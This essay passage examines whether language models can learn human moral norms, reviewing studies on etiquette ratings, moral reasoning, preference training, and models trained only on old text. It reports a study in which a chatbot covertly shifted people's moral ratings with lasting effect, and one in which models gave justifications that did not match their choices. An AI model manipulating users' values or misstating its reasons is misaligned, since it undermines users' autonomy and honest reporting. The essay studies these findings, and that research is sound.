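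GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, like the human ratings, it still did better than 553 of the people. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they tested later that year, each did better than at least 96 per cent of the people.

However, the model predicted the average rating, while people gave their own ratings. If the average for crying on a bus is 5, someone who rates it 9 is four points off, even if they know that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues think the comparison is fair because such ratings mostly reflect a shared standard, but they suggest that future studies also ask people to predict the average.

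The results are good evidence that a model can state norms of etiquette correctly. But etiquette is an easy case, because what is acceptable on a bus depends largely on what people accept. The meaning of a word is similar in this way, but the injustice of slavery did not depend on what slave owners accepted.

Written records are also uneven, because people who could write, publish and preserve their work left far more text than others did. In the harbour town that cheats its winter crews, the townspeople would probably write the newspaper and keep the accounts, while the crewmen might leave a few letters in languages that few people there can read. An observer on the quay would see all 400 men, but a model with only the town's archive might have little evidence that they existed.

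Reading therefore helps a model state the norms people accept and gives it their reasons for them. But it weakens the parallel with the naturalist, because a model's training text is full of views about how humans ought to live. A model's answer that cheating the crewmen is unjust may come from people who said so, as a student's might. This does not make the answer wrong, but it would not be the discovery by observation described in the argument from natural history.

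### Tests of moral reasoning

A model that has read people's moral arguments might be able to both predict people's ratings and reason with those arguments. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) explains the difference with an example from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and so would not be good at maths.

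*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas, each with a philosopher's list of the points a good analysis should cover. In earlier tests, models wrote analyses of the dilemmas, and even strong models covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists, as the philosophers had.

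Another model judged that lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points on 100 dilemmas. The same models' written analyses had covered 68 to 72 per cent. In another comparison, of 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 cases of a model raising a point that the philosopher had missed, and 2,542 of the reverse. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that philosophers may not count all such points as moral considerations.

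This result is better than earlier studies had suggested, and it shows that models know what people consider relevant to a moral problem. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh those considerations. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, covered 86.2 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so writing a good list seems easy for language models. Zhu and Lazar think that their other results also support an ability to weigh considerations, but they say they cannot use their method to judge whether a recommendation follows from the analysis.

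Models can also reach the usual verdict for unusual reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and seven models and asked for verdicts and reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of annotators in 88 to 89 per cent of cases.

In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. In cases about duties and excuses, the annotators also cited promise-keeping more often than any other principle, and the models cited it much less. This gap is worrying for an observer of humans because Anscombe's followers rely heavily on promises to explain what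 humans need.

The annotators did not agree closely with one another either. On a scale where 1 means choosing identical principles, their overlap in everyday cases was 0.42, compared with 0.35 between annotators and models. There were only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background. The study shows that verdicts can match even when the reasons differ, but it does not show that the models' reasons were worse. Machidon and colleagues do not treat the majority's answer as the moral truth.

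### Answers shaped by approval

Mech's wolves had no influence over what he wrote about them, but people do influence what a language model says about humans. After a model has learned from text, developers usually have people choose between possible answers, then train the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred.

This training can help an outsider because people can correct a model that has misunderstood them, as villagers correct a linguist. Children also learn ethics partly from the approval of adults. But the training rewards answers that people like, whether or not those answers are right.

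Suppose a developer trains a model on the preferences of everyone in the harbour town, counting each person equally. The 400 crewmen prefer the model to say that the town treats them unjustly, and the 3,000 townspeople prefer it to say that the town treats the crewmen fairly. About 88 per cent of the feedback then favours the townspeople's answer. This would push the model to keep giving that answer even if it were wrong, whereas a biologist who was wrong about wolves would face no such pressure to repeat the mistake.

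*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that models trained on today's preferences also learn today's moral blind spots. *token and taboo*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of America in 1850, where it would have been taboo to say that there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. A model trained to be harmless by the standards of that time might have avoided saying so. The post's author finds that current models already discuss ethics quite well, but worries that training them to be harmless makes them worse at questioning taboos.

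Such training may also teach a model to sound wise. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified 13 models' explanations on a well-known scale of moral development whose highest stages few people reach. Regardless of size, the models overwhelmingly used the language of those stages. Some also gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models acquire it in training, though the evidence for that cause is only correlational.

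This makes it harder to interpret studies in which people rate a model's moral advice. A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time.

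Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly addressed this objection by including experts. They used 20 dilemmas published in Appiah's column after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen his answers, whereas GPT-4o might have seen some of the columns in Dillion's study. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that its style would not reveal which advice was AI-generated.

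Their raters were 17 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online, none of whom knew who had written which advice. Some rated the advice for usefulness, and their ratings of GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. Others chose between the two answers, and picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The 11 experts in this second group picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

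GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones might do better. But even if everyone preferred a model's advice, that would only show that they found it more useful. Style may explain part of the preference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that it did in an earlier comparison with undergraduates' answers. And if developers train models on people's preferences, it is not surprising that people prefer the results.

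Models can also change the people they learn from. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that discussed an immoral act with people who had rated how wrong it was. The chatbot was instructed to push low ratings up and high ratings down without telling people. The changes in their ratings lasted beyond the conversation. If such conversations become common, later records of human values will partly reflect what chatbots said. Zoo enclosures misled wolf researchers in a similar way, but they could go and look at wild packs, whereas it may become hard to find people whom AI has not influenced.

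### Does the observer have to be alive?

Unlike a language model, a naturalist is a living thing, with a body that can be hungry, injured or ill. The study of oaks suggests that this is only a small advantage. Botanists have never drawn water through roots and cannot imagine what it would be like to be an oak, if it is like anything. They found out what roots are for by comparing trees and seeing what happened when roots failed. Being alive may have helped them recognise growth and damage, but a model can learn about these from biology books.

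Humans share experiences that a model lacks, so a model may miss things that every human knows from experience. Some of GPT-4.5's errors about manners seem to be of this kind. People gave waving to a friend in one's own room an average rating of 7.72, while the model estimated 3.02. For reading in church, the average was 6.43 and the model's estimate was 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were probably thinking of hymns and prayers, while the model treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. They conclude that fully understanding social life may require experience as well as text.

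The later models make this explanation less convincing. Their estimates for waving to a friend were off by only 0.13 to 1.13 points, though none of them had a body or had ever had a friend over. Some errors persisted. All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the cinema, by 1.5 to 3 points. The researchers tentatively suggest that films and books show such kisses more often than they show the annoyance of people sitting nearby. If so, the models needed better records of what cinema-goers think rather than experience of going to the cinema.

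Being alive matters more to Thompson's argument about the phrase "the life form I bear", because that argument assumes that only living things think. If he is right, a language model that is not alive does not think, and "outsider" may be the wrong word for it because it is not inquiring. If a model can think without being alive, his assumption is false, and the phrase refers to nothing when the model uses it.

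Like a Martian, a model cannot learn about humans by reflecting on its own life form, but it can use what humans have written about hunger, pain and their reasons for acting. So not being alive does little to stop an AI from stating human norms correctly, unless some part of those norms can't be put into words.

### A test with old records

All of these studies compare models with people living now. A model that accurately predicts what people approve of doesn't show whether they are right to approve of it. For example, a perfect model of white American opinion in 1850 would have labeled interracial marriage wrong.

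A harder test would be whether a model trained only on text written before a certain date could anticipate moral changes that people later made for good reasons. The AI researcher Owain Evans describes such systems, which he calls "vintage" models, in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. Several already exist, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1930.

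1. Train a model only on text from before the chosen date, and question it about later events to check that nothing newer has slipped in.
2. List practices that most people accepted at that date. Mark the ones that people later gave up for good reasons.
3. Ask the model which practices on the list are wrong and why, without telling it which ones people gave up.
4. Count the marked practices it objects to, and also the unmarked ones.
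5. Check whether its reasons are good ones.

The unmarked practices matter because a model that objected to everything would never miss a reform. Suppose people later gave up ten of the 100 practices on the list for good reasons. A model that objects to all 100 catches all ten but shows no judgement. A model that objects to 20 and catches eight does much better than chance, since 20 chosen at random would include two of the ten on average.

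The model would also need to do more than repeat the critics of its time. Text from before 1780 includes both Quaker attacks on slavery and defences of it. A model that sided with the Quakers would have picked a good minority view out of a record full of bad ones, even though it would not have invented the argument. We would want roughly that kind of judgment from an outsider studying humans.

The test should not require a model to predict when a reform will happen. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains that the movement against Britain's slave trade formed in the late 1780s largely because of circumstances the American Revolution had created. A model could identify the trade as wrong without foreseeing the revolution, and skill at political forecasting could be enough to predict the movement without any judgment that it was right.

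### What old models have done so far

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model they trained on English text from before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie's and GPT-5.5's judgments of 12 practices, including contraception, the death penalty and paid work for married women. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of them. In talkie's answers, for example, spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable, and marriages between people of different races would be unsuccessful.

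Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, so the two models might differ less on morality in general. They were studying how conversations with talkie change people's views of the past, not whether it could anticipate reforms. Still, talkie's answers suggest that a model trained on old text will mostly repeat old opinions unless something prompts it to question them. Yakura and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict and a reason of at most 12 words, which left talkie little room to reconsider. Talkie is also far less capable than current models, so its failing a proper version of the test would not be surprising.

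Keeping later ideas out is difficult too. Some newer text got into talkie's training data, so it can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used a modern Claude model to rate talkie's answers during training, which they acknowledge makes it behave less like a product of its period. If talkie had objected to spanking, it would have been hard to tell whether it had worked out the objection from old texts or picked it up from newer sources.

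ProgressGym comes closer to the proposed test. Qiu and colleagues used texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to make models that stand in for people of each century. They then trained an AI on each century's preferences in turn and scored how close its values came to those of later centuries. Some versions of the AI followed each century's preferences, while others tried to project the trend forward. With one training method, the best projection scored 29.5 and the best follower 23.3. With another, following scored slightly higher, at 31.7 to 31.3. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

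Exposure to later ideas was a more serious problem for these models than for talkie, because the researchers built them from models already trained on modern text. The scoring also does not fit the purpose here, because it rewards closeness to later values whether or not those values were better. If a later century had been crueller, an AI would have scored higher by anticipating the cruelty. Qiu and colleagues chose this approach to avoid assuming which direction counts as progress.

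### Who decides which changes were good

To fix the scoring, someone has to decide which changes were improvements. This is easier when a change corrected a factual mistake, as when women graduates showed that study had not ruined their health. For other changes, the outsider might trust criticism that lasts and that the people criticized come to accept. But by that rule, the voting restrictions in the American South could have counted as a successful reform in 1940.

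Tests of scientific discovery have less of this problem. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. If a model proposed the theory, researchers could check it against observations instead of relying on later physicists' approval. Astronomers did this in 1919, when they measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse. No similar measurement would show that the abolition of slavery was an improvement.

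The people who mark the list of practices therefore have to use their own ethical views, which may be wrong. If American experts had run the test in 1927 on a model trained on text from before 1850, they might have counted forced sterilisation among the good changes and marked the model down for objecting to it. In 1927, the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people it considered unfit, and many educated Americans thought such laws were progressive.

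We have good reasons to think that those experts would have been wrong and that our own list would be better. But these reasons are moral, and people would need to accept them before treating a high score as evidence that the model had got human norms right.
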